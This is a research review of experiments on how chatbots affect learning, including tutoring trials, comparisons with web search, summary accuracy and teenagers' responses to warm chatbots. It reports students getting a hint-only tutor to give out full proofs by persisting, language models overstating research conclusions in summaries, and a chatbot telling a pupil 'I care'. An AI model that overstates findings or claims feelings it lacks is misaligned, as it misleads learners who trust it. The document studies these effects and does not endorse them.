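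Teachers also gave GPT Tutor the solution to each problem and a list of likely mistakes. In one exercise, pupils had to find the line through the point (-2, 3) parallel to 2x - 3y + 5 = 0. The instructions listed the four steps to the answer, 2x - 3y + 13 = 0, and noted that a pupil might take the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3. GPT Base had none of this material. Because GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the correct ones to work from, we cannot tell from the experiment how much each difference contributed to the results.

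### Practice scores and exam scores

The table shows average scores out of 100. The score for each chatbot group is the textbook group's average plus the researchers' estimate of the difference between the two groups, which adjusts for pupils' earlier grades, their teachers and the graders.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
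| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. Because the average was so low, that 17% amounts to about five marks out of a hundred. It is also about 0.2 standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing results from different tests. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. A loss of 0.2 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile.)

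Every version of the analysis showed a loss, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 10 marks. A simpler comparison of averages, which the researchers had registered before the study, gave a loss of 3.5 marks. Including pupils who had skipped the background survey raised it to 6.9.

The GPT Tutor group's exam average was 0.4 marks below the textbook group's, with an interval from about three marks below to two above. The hints removed all or nearly all of the harm, but over these four sessions they produced no detectable gain in exam marks, even though pupils more than doubled their practice scores.

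One possible reason is that GPT Tutor's feedback showed pupils when an answer was right. They could keep changing an answer until it was correct, so their practice marks may have reflected the feedback as much as their own skill. The textbook group had also practised solving problems alone, which is reasonable preparation for an exam taken without help. Both chatbots narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice, but there was no sign of this in the exam.

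### Why the plain chatbot did harm

When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, only 51% of its answers were correct. Another 42% had flawed reasoning, and 8% used a sound method but got the arithmetic wrong. The pupils might have done badly in the exam because they had learned wrong methods from the chatbot, or because they had used it as a "crutch", copying its answers without doing the thinking that practice is meant to prompt.

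Bastani and colleagues used the matched practice and exam problems to test these explanations. The chatbot's errors clearly hurt pupils during practice. The researchers estimated that the GPT Base group would score 36 marks above the textbook group on a problem the chatbot always solved correctly, but about 9 marks below it on one where its reasoning was always flawed. If pupils had learned those flawed methods, they should also have done worse on the matching exam problems, but the researchers detected no sign of this. Arithmetic slips lowered practice marks about as much as flawed reasoning did, although high-school pupils should catch them more easily. Both results suggest that pupils were copying without reading closely.

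The evidence for the crutch explanation is good but incomplete. On problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 marks, but the margin of error included zero. Some of the harm may therefore have come from the chatbot's mistakes.

The chat logs support the crutch explanation. In the first session, 38% of pupils' opening messages to GPT Base just repeated the question, 29% asked for the answer and only 8% asked for help. By the fourth session, the most common opening message was a request for the answer, at 36%. Among pupils with GPT Tutor, the most common opening message by then was an attempted answer, at 24%. These pupils also sent more messages per problem and spent 13% more time with the chatbot.

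Pupils misjudged how the AI tools affected their learning. After each exam, those with GPT Base rated their learning and performance about as highly as the textbook group did. Those with GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better than the textbook group. When the researchers asked how many minutes of exam time pupils would give up for AI help, the GPT Tutor group offered nearly four minutes more than the textbook group.

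This misjudgement makes the harm hard to correct, because pupils who feel well prepared have no reason to practise differently. It also casts doubt on surveys that ask pupils whether AI helps them learn. Two-thirds of the American teenagers who used AI for schoolwork told NORC that it helped them understand their work, but the Turkish pupils with GPT Base might well have said the same.

### Adults who lost an assistant that was always right

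The chatbot in the Turkish experiment was wrong half the time, so the experiment could not show what effect an accurate one would have. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the solution to every problem in advance, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the correct answer. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments. People in the AI group worked through a series of problems with the assistant, then lost it without warning and had three more problems to work on alone. A control group worked on all the problems without AI. People in both groups could skip a problem at any time.

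The table shows the results for the last three problems, with effect sizes in standard deviations in brackets.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% (-0.45) | 20% / 11% (0.27) |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% (-0.20) | 10% / 7% (0.10, not significant) |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% (-0.42) | 8% / 1% (0.42) |

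The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. To exclude people who could not do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But people in the AI group could pass this test without knowing fractions by copying the AI's answers. After all exclusions, the control group had lost 26% of its members and the AI group 3%, which left the AI group with more people who were weak at fractions.

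The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment, on reading, didn't have this flaw and found clear differences in both measures. But it was the smallest of the three, and its effect on problems solved could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.73 standard deviations. The claim that AI reduces persistence therefore depends mostly on this one small experiment.

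Participants also lost no money by skipping problems, since they earned about three dollars however many they solved. Someone who skips a fraction problem in an online survey might well persist with homework that counts toward a grade. The adults had presumably learned fractions years earlier, so ten minutes with an assistant could hardly have stopped them from acquiring the skill. It more likely deprived them of a warm-up or made working alone feel more tedious. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

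In the second experiment, the losses were concentrated among people who had asked for answers, who made up 61% of the AI group. They later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The answer-seekers also skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% among the hint-seekers. The researchers warn that this comparison does not show cause and effect, because people chose how to use the assistant.

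Another figure supports the warning. The 12% who said they had not used the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group, even though both groups had worked alone. The assistant cannot have improved the fraction skills of people who didn't use it, so those who chose to do without it were probably more able or more motivated. Likewise, the answer-seekers may have been less able or less motivated from the start. All the groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but its three easy problems could not detect small differences between people.

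### Undergraduates who learned more with ChatGPT

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a benefit from a chatbot with no special instructions. The researchers gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write a 500-word essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Everyone then took a short test without AI and returned about a week later for another test and another essay, also without AI.

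The students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on the first test. This was a modest gain, equal to a third of one question on the five-question test. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, about three-quarters of the original gain. Their later essays were also better in style and relevance. Some students with AI access broke the rules during the first test, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

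These results may differ from the Turkish ones because of how students spent their time. Those with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. The chatbot did some of the drafting, while the test covered facts and concepts, which students can learn by reading. The Turkish pupils had the chatbot solve problems for them, which was the skill their exam tested. Cognitive offloading may therefore do most harm when students hand over the skill they will later need, and may even help when it frees time to practise that skill. This is an interpretation, because the two groups also differed in age, subject and probably motivation, and neither study tested both kinds of task on the same students.

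Among the Middlebury students who used AI, Contractor and Reyes classed 49% as "augmentation" users, who mainly asked for explanations, and 32% as "automation" users, who had it write for them. The augmentation users still had their gains in test scores a week later. The automation users wrote better essays while they had AI, but that advantage disappeared without it. As in the experiment with fractions, the students had chosen for themselves how to use AI. Students with better grades and admission-test scores also tended to gain more, so free access to AI could widen the gap between strong and weak students.

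### Tutors that ask questions

Several trials have tested chatbots that guide students with questions, as GPT Tutor did. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM Team at Google and the British education company Eedi describe a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Whenever a pupil got the first question on a mathematics topic wrong, Eedi's website offered either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a human or LearnLM, a Google model trained further for teaching. A human checked each of LearnLM's messages before the pupil saw it.

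After a session with LearnLM, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a pre-written hint. The advantage over hints is convincing, but the advantage over human tutors is less so, since the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial randomly assigned pupils to a human tutor or LearnLM at each session, so one pupil could have both, and it could not show the effect of months with only one. It also had no group that used a plain chatbot.

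The human supervisors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with trivial changes or none. They found five factual errors in 3,617 messages and nothing harmful. They most often stepped in to speed up the conversation, because pupils who had already understood grew frustrated with more questions. Without supervision, the tutor would have kept asking, and a frustrated teenager at home can switch to another chatbot.

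Undergraduates in a course on mathematical proof at Carnegie Mellon University used a hint-giving chatbot without such supervision. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, gave 75 students early access to two AI tools, while 78 others waited until after the next exam. One tool was a chatbot instructed to ask guiding questions and avoid complete proof steps. The other commented on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points. It lowered exam scores by an estimated 2.47 points, which was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval excluded any gain larger than about 0.7 points.

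The logs show how students got around the hints. One student replied to a guiding question with "I don't know, tell me" and then asked outright for the answer, and each time the chatbot supplied a little more of the proof. In another conversation, the chatbot confused two quantities and gave the student a wrong formula. Instructing a chatbot to withhold answers is therefore weak protection if students can get them by persisting, and it doesn't make the hints correct. GPT Tutor's teacher-written solutions were meant to prevent incorrect hints.

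Once everyone had access, every additional 100 messages to the chatbot were associated with an exam score about three points lower, even after adjusting for earlier exam results and self-confidence. The tool that required an attempt first showed no such pattern. Chen and colleagues recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor, but this part of their evidence is correlational. Less confident students sent more messages, and students struggling with the new material may have both asked for more help and done worse in the exam.

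OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the company's trial of study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides students through a problem step by step. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. Some used one of two versions of study mode, and the rest used online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. The difference in neuroscience was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time.

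The result suggests that study mode can be better than searching the web without AI. But no group in this trial used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether study mode is better than the chatbot most students already use. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the answer. It calls these results early and has published a summary of them on its website while its analysis continues.

### Teaching students how to use a chatbot

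Another approach is to change students' habits instead of the chatbot. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tried this with about 300 econometrics students at a Chilean university, all of whom had access to a version of ChatGPT with their course materials. Before the midterm, a randomly chosen third received messages encouraging them to use it. Reported use rose by 11 percentage points, but midterm results did not improve.

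Before the final exam, about half the students, again chosen at random, received three emails suggesting that they ask the chatbot to work as a tutor, check its answers and have it write practice questions. These students scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the exam and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass. The gain came from open questions that required reasoning, and multiple-choice results did not change detectably.

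Three emails are an easy safeguard to provide, and this is one of the stronger results in favour of guidance. It is less clear why the emails worked. They increased tutor-style use by only 10 percentage points. If they helped only through that increase, the students who changed their habits would have had to improve by about two standard deviations each, which is hard to believe. The emails probably also helped in other ways, perhaps by giving students ready-made prompts for extra practice or by reminding them to study. The participants were in their early twenties and needed to pass the course to continue their degree, so a 14-year-old with less at stake might ignore the emails.

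### What separates helpful from harmful use

In November 2026, Stanford SCALE, an education research initiative, published a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues of the causal evidence. They included 52 papers, 42 of which tested AI tools for students. They conclude that AI seems to help more when students use it to understand unfamiliar material than when they use it to complete assignments, though neither use consistently improves learning. In one trial they summarise, Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished much sooner but did worse on a surprise test 45 days later.

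The economist David Deming came to a similar view after reading 75 studies, most of them randomised trials. Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, counted 49 with broadly positive results, 16 with mixed or null results and 10 with negative ones. Deming thinks letting AI think and write for you is harmful, but that students who do their own thinking first can use it as an excellent tutor and critic. Deming had been much more pessimistic in January 2026, when only a few good studies existed.

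A count like this gives a trial of 60 students the same weight as one of 6,000, and it mixes comparisons with textbooks, web searches, human tutors and ordinary lessons. To check whether researchers might be hiding failures, Deming looked at the 14 studies with a confirmed plan registered in advance and found that 9 were positive, about the same share as in the whole set. That is reassuring, but 14 studies are too few to settle the matter, because 9 out of 14 is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 35% and 87%.

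Withholding answers does not reliably help. In a trial by Cao and colleagues, which Walker and colleagues include in their review, 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Some received the correct answer and an explanation at once, while others first got encouragement and hints. Those who saw the answer at once did better on the later test. The Stanford reviewers suggest that the content of the help may matter more than its format, since GPT Tutor used hints that teachers had written for each problem, while the chatbot in this trial made up its own and eventually revealed the answer. Students in the trial had also attempted the task before getting feedback, so even those who saw the answer at once had already done their own thinking and could use the answer to correct it.

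Direct tests of "think first" are not very encouraging either. In another trial in the review, 97 American graduate students wrote hints to help others fix faulty code. Some could see the AI's hints only after submitting their own. Their hints improved, but they did no better on the final learning test than students who could ask the AI from the start. Deming's advice is sensible and fits the results from Turkey, but it may help students less when it is required than when they choose to follow it.

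Some of the largest trials in schools tested hint-giving tutors, with conflicting results. Oreopoulos and colleagues studied 6,997 American pupils in grades 6 to 8 who practised mathematics online with or without an AI tutor. The tutor slowed pupils down, so they completed fewer questions, and it did not improve their overall results on a later test. It did improve their results on one type of question they had practised, but only when the program made them answer three in a row correctly before moving on.

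In Sierra Leone, by contrast, 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8 took part in a Google trial of Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that teaches step by step. Over eight weeks, teachers used it in half of their mathematics lessons, and scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching. Pupils using it worked in pairs, with goals set by the teacher and class discussions, so the trial measured the combined effect of the chatbot and these practices. The gain was larger for pupils who were already good at mathematics. The two trials are consistent with the idea that a tutor helps more when something outside the chatbot, such as a teacher or a mastery rule, keeps pupils working, but neither was designed to test this idea against the alternatives.

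Pupils' preferences are a poor guide to which methods work. Among 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 who studied two texts, those who took notes, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. The pupils still preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

### What remains untested in schools

Walker and colleagues found that most of the new studies of students took place in universities, and only five of the 28 were in American schools. They also found no evidence on whether gains from AI tools last long-term. The Turkish exams came minutes after the practice, and the longest delay in the Middlebury experiment was a week. A teenager who uses chatbots for homework throughout high school may lose far more practice than these trials could measure, or may get bad marks and learn to use chatbots differently.

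The Turkish pupils could open only the chatbot assigned to their class, and a teacher and a research assistant watched to make sure of it. When GPT Tutor withheld an answer, its pupils could not ask another chatbot, as they could at home. The experiment shows that a hint-giving tutor can protect pupils who have no alternative, but it did not test whether teenagers would choose one when homework is due the next day.

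A much larger study in Estonia may show how such tools affect learning over several months. OpenAI is running it with the University of Tartu and Stanford SCALE, and plans to include nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18.

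## Ready-made answers and shallow knowledge: chatbots compared with web search

Most of the school trials compared a chatbot with a textbook, an ordinary lesson or another chatbot. Some researchers have compared chatbots with web search, because pupils at home can use Google instead of ChatGPT. Most of their experiments suggest that people learn less, or less deeply, from ready-made answers, though one careful trial found the reverse. The answers can also be less accurate than their sources, because chatbots often leave out qualifications when they summarise research.

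### Advice written from a summary or from links

In October 2025, the marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun published seven experiments in *PNAS Nexus*, conducted online and in the laboratory with a total of 10,462 people. Participants learned about a topic from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice about it, for instance to a friend.

People risk learning less deeply from a summary even when the core facts are the same, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). If the facts are the same, the thinner advice would have to come from how people take them in.

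In a statement from New Mexico State University, where Yun teaches, Yun explains that people searching the web have to write queries, compare sources and combine what they find, and that a summary removes this work. Suppose someone wants to train a puppy. If one web page recommends a crate and another warns against it, they have to work out why the pages differ and which advice suits their dog. A summary that recommends a crate for short periods may be sound, but the reader hasn't had to do this reasoning.

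The researchers measured depth partly by asking participants about their own knowledge, and those who had read summaries reported shallower knowledge. They also showed the advice to 1,501 people who did not know how its writers had learned about the topic. *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (infoDOCKET, 2025) reports that these readers found the advice based on summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

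These blind ratings are better evidence than the self-reports, but they still measure knowledge indirectly. Someone who learned just as much from a summary might feel less involved in the topic and write less about it. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants were paid the same regardless of the quality of their advice. The result held in later experiments on topics that mattered to participants, but a student facing an exam has a stronger reason to read on after the summary.

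### An exam after practice with ChatGPT or Bing

Li, Liu and Ye randomly assigned college students to practice with a search engine based on Bing, standard ChatGPT, or a ChatGPT instructed to guide them toward the answer, then measured learning with an exam. The sample was 583 students in 12 analytics courses, according to Humanitarians' *The Answer Machine*, a blog review of the researchers' 2026 working paper. Students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher in practice than those with the search engine. On the later exam, with only pencil and paper, they scored 4.18% lower, according to the abstract in Duke Kunshan University's *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (2026).

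The loss was limited to questions with set options, such as multiple choice. On questions that students had to answer in their own words, the ChatGPT group did better than the search group. This is some evidence against the idea that summaries produce shallow knowledge, since shallow knowledge should show most when people have to explain something themselves. The difference may arise because a chatbot can answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, whereas its answer to an open question contains an explanation that students can learn from.

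The search engine was also a weak comparison because students were 3.8 times more likely to use ChatGPT than to use the search engine. If that figure compares the shares of problems on which students used each tool, the search group searched on about a quarter of the problems at most. The trial would then partly compare ChatGPT with working alone, as the Turkish experiment did, and provide weaker evidence about the value of searching.

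The guided version, which withheld final answers as GPT Tutor did, raised exam scores by 9.23% compared with the search engine. Its users spent about half a minute longer on each problem than users of standard ChatGPT. Students recognised the advantages of the guided version but relied more on the standard one.

### What people stop doing when they use a chatbot

Neither of these studies followed people long enough to show how a chatbot changes their habits. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) had adults learn about nutrition and meal planning for eight days, randomly assigning each to ChatGPT or to Google Search with its AI summaries switched off. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day on a set subtopic and described in a diary how they had learned about it.

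The table shows the share of diary entries that mentioned each behaviour.

| Behaviour | ChatGPT (98 entries) | Google (140 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Started with a narrow or personal question | 33% | 4% |
| Browsed without a specific question | 9% | 44% |
| Chose information by how credible it seemed | 0% | 31% |
| Checked information against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Came away with something ready to use, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |

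One participant asked ChatGPT how much of each macronutrient (carbohydrate, protein and fat) a balanced meal should contain. ChatGPT replied with a meal plan and then a grocery list. Someone who asked Google much the same question ended up on a dietitian's blog that gave the recommended range for each nutrient, which would help with any meal. The ChatGPT user planned to keep using it for meal plans after the study.

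Despite these differences, people ended satisfied in 88% of the ChatGPT entries and 89% of the Google entries. But some ChatGPT users missed having control over what they read, and a few wrote that they ought to check an answer but did not describe doing so.

The evidence that the ChatGPT group learned less is weak. On the final test, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 points and the Google group 12.86. Mittal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.069 for this difference, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-value also appears to be one-sided, meaning it includes only chance results in which ChatGPT does worse. Including chance results in both directions would roughly double it, to about 0.14.

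Google users did much better on two questions. On one, which required interpreting a nutrition label, 95% of the Google group and 57% of the ChatGPT group answered correctly. ChatGPT users had complained in their diaries that they saw no real labels. But the researchers compared the groups on every multiple-choice question, so one or two large gaps could arise by chance. Only 35 of the 80 participants finished, 14 with ChatGPT and 21 with Google, and those who stayed with ChatGPT may have been the ones who liked it.

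### Students who had a chatbot as well as the web

The Middlebury experiment also compared a chatbot with web search, since its control group could use Google, Wikipedia and the college library. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes revise the AI group's advantage from 6.7 to 7.2 percentage points on the first test and from 5.1 to 3.9 a week later. The 3.9-point advantage is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). They also reclassify how students used AI. Only 9% of the users, perhaps six or seven people, now count as having left the work entirely to the chatbot, so the earlier finding that such students lost their advantage depends on very few cases.

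The essays in this trial are harder to reconcile with Melumad and Yun's result. A week after using AI, students wrote about the topic again without it. Graders who did not know which group each student was in rated the AI group's use of evidence and examples 0.35 standard deviations higher than the control group's. The AI group's essays were also no more alike than other students'. If the chatbot had left students with a thin, generic grasp of the topic, their essays should have used evidence less well and been more alike.

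The two studies may disagree because they gave people different choices. Melumad and Yun compared a summary with a list of links. The Middlebury students with access to ChatGPT could use it alongside the web, and they spent a larger share of their time reading and searching. All the Middlebury students also received an introductory text. The chatbot added to their search for information, but it largely replaced searching for Melumad and Yun's participants. The Middlebury students could also earn lottery tickets based on their scores.

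Contractor and Reyes cite a result from Chinese secondary schools that supports this reading. The pupils whose exam scores suffered from AI were mainly those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who spent as long on it as other pupils scored just as well. *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation? (2024)* partly supports each side. It compared books, the web and ChatGPT among 92 students and found no loss in their understanding of key concepts with ChatGPT, although they remembered less than with books.

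### Summaries that drop the qualifications

While all these experiments tested how much people learned from an answer, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether the answer was faithful to its source. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten language models and looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader: describing a result as true of a whole group instead of the people studied, using the present tense for what the paper reported in the past tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

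An invented example shows all three. A paper reports: "Among 64 fifteen-year-olds at one boarding school, those who napped for 20 minutes after lunch recalled 12% more new vocabulary that evening. A week later there was no difference." A chatbot summarises this as "Napping improves memory in teenagers, so students should nap when they revise." A pupil revising for next week's exam would not learn from the summary that the benefit disappeared within a week.

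In one real example from the study, the original abstract said that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion by these standards. When the researchers asked only for a summary, the number rose to 31 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with LLaMA 3.3. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies increased the number for most of them. It rose to 80 with ChatGPT-4o, although it fell to 24 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

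Peters and Chin-Yee also compared chatbots' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not detectably broader than the originals. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the chatbots' summaries as in the experts', which means chatbots drew such conclusions more often, but less than 4.85 times as often. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, about 68% of the chatbots' would, a little over twice as many.

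The experts were a demanding comparison. As the researchers acknowledge, a university press office has more reason to exaggerate, and a pupil who searches the web may well find its version. Their definition of a broad conclusion also includes some changes that would mislead few readers, such as a summary saying coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of irregular heartbeat where the abstract said it "did not result in significantly more" of them.

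The researchers tested the newest of these models in March 2025, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. Most of the newer models in the study broadened conclusions more often than the older ones, so although better reasoning might since have fixed the problem, there is little reason to assume it has. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training rewards confident, widely applicable answers because the people who rate replies tend to prefer them. If so, the problem would persist until developers test for it directly.

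### Telling users when an answer is uncertain

Users have no reason to doubt an answer that leaves out a qualification, so one remedy is for the chatbot to state its uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable (2024)* measured how often people relied on a model's answer when it was introduced with different phrases. Only 4% did so after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's". The percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase probably got only about 25 responses, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

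People clearly respond to the wording, but this protects them only when the model hedges on answers it gets wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and people accept 92% of its confident answers and 4% of its hedged ones. The table shows roughly how many answers they would accept.

| How the assistant hedges | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
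| Never | 18 | 74 |
| On 20 answers, 12 of them wrong | 8 | 67 |
| On 20 answers picked at random | 15 | 60 |

Well-placed hedges would keep users from accepting ten wrong answers and seven right ones. Random hedges would keep them from accepting only three or four wrong answers, along with fourteen right ones. Models' poor estimates of their own certainty are therefore a serious problem for this safeguard. Users may also stop paying attention to hedges that appear on every answer, and a short experiment would not detect this.

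### Source links and visible contradictions

When a chatbot links to its sources, the user still has to check them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers presented as coming from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service. They varied whether each answer was correct, had an explanation and had clickable sources, and they showed every participant a mixture.

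Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made people accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones, though they increased acceptance of right answers less than explanations did. Sources therefore avoid the main drawback of hedging, which makes people reject right answers along with wrong ones.

People rated an answer's justification more highly and found the answer easier to act on when it came with sources, explanations or both. They also felt more confident and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Although that is welcome when the answer is right, it removes a chance to catch errors.

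Links help only people who click on them or notice when a source looks doubtful. Kim and colleagues mention one study in which participants rarely clicked, and another in which AI search engines often cited inaccurate sources or made statements their sources did not support. In the nutrition study, ChatGPT users consulted another source in only three of 98 diary entries, and two of those entries came from the same person. People in an experiment who know their task is to find the right answer probably check more than a teenager does at home.

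People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted them, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. The comparison included no explanations for right answers, so it does not show how many right answers people would reject because of a contradiction. Kim and colleagues suggest that products could highlight contradictions for users. As models improve, though, contradictions may decline faster than mistakes, so a smaller share of mistakes would come with a contradiction to highlight.

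### Making users do some of the work first

A product can also require users to write down their own answer before they see the AI's. A user who writes 40 and then reads 60 knows there is a disagreement to resolve, which they might have missed if they had only read the AI's answer. The extra step takes time, and users may stick to their own answer even when the AI's is better. The step can't help much with a subject the user knows nothing about, because a blind guess gives them no reason to question the AI's answer.

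Researchers have tested similar ways of making students contribute something of their own when learning with AI. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners toward using the same AI tool in this way, for instance with a tutor that withheld answers, a structured series of prompts or a requirement to take notes. Test scores rose in four of them, by between 0.13 and 0.22 standard deviations in three and by 0.78 in the fourth. In the other two, a hint-giving tutor taught no more than ordinary ChatGPT did, and written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results.

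The note-taking experiment involved English pupils aged 14 and 15, so it is the most direct evidence here about minors. Pupils who had to take notes while using the chatbot scored 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations higher than those who used only the chatbot, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 55th percentile. But the researchers did not plant errors to test whether taking notes made pupils more sceptical. The experiments with hedges and links also do not show how teenagers in particular respond. A 14-year-old who believes that AI has already separated true from false may take a link as proof that the answer is right and not open it.

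## Friendly chatbots and emotional reliance: experiments and teenagers' own accounts

Young adolescents feel closer to a chatbot when it has a relational style. In adults, that style increases the desire for AI company without improving wellbeing. The finding about adults comes from month-long trials that did not include teenagers, so the best evidence on teenagers' attachment to chatbots is what they write about it themselves.

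### Two replies to a pupil whose group ignored them

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two short conversations between a pupil and a chatbot. In both, groupmates had ignored the pupil's ideas for a school project, and the chatbot encouraged the pupil to speak up. In the relational version, the chatbot wrote, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the plain version, it said that AI has no feelings and that many students feel left out in such situations. The conversations were about the same length, and participants read them in random order.

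Among adolescents, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the plain one and 19% liked both equally, excluding 31 who were unsure or wanted neither. Parents were warier of the relational style, but 53% still chose it for their children, while 29% chose the plain one and 18% liked both equally.

On a five-point scale, adolescents rated the relational chatbot 3.62 for emotional closeness and the plain one 2.83. They also found the relational one more human-like, likeable and trustworthy. It scored higher for helpfulness too (4.29 against 3.88), but that difference was not statistically significant, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the two seemed similarly helpful. The plain style may well have made the chatbot seem less helpful, though, because the gap in helpfulness was wider than the gap in trust (3.95 against 3.64), which was significant.

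The researchers measured distress and relationships on scales with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot scored higher than those who preferred the plain one for anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and stress (55.8 against 51.6). Parents rated the first group's family relationships lower (46.6 against 51.9). That group's peer relationships were weaker than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots, but not detectably weaker than those of adolescents who preferred the plain one. Depressive symptoms, which parents also rated, did not differ.

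Most adolescents preferred the relational style, and this group's anxiety was close to average, so the style did not appeal mainly to troubled teenagers. The calmest adolescents were somewhat more likely to resist it, and the plain chatbot's supporters, only about 35 adolescents, were unusually calm.

Rating someone else's conversation for a few minutes is also very different from confiding in a chatbot every night. The ratings cannot show whether these adolescents would keep using the chatbot, see less of their friends or tire of the style. They also cannot show whether weak relationships make the relational style attractive or result from using such chatbots.

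The plain version was both honest about being a machine and stiff in tone ("Research shows clearly sharing feelings can help improve teamwork"). A chatbot could be warm without claiming to care, but the experiment did not include one.

### A month of ChatGPT for 981 adults

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned personal topics (such as what the user felt grateful for), impersonal topics (such as the history of technology) or a free choice. The nine resulting conditions had about 109 people each.

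Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, contact with family and friends from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5. They also measured compulsive use.

The assigned condition made little difference. After adjustment for time spent, voice users scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower than text users on loneliness and 0.07 to 0.11 lower on dependence. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (by 0.03) but slightly less dependent (by 0.06). These results are evidence against the idea that a more human-sounding chatbot always creates more dependence.

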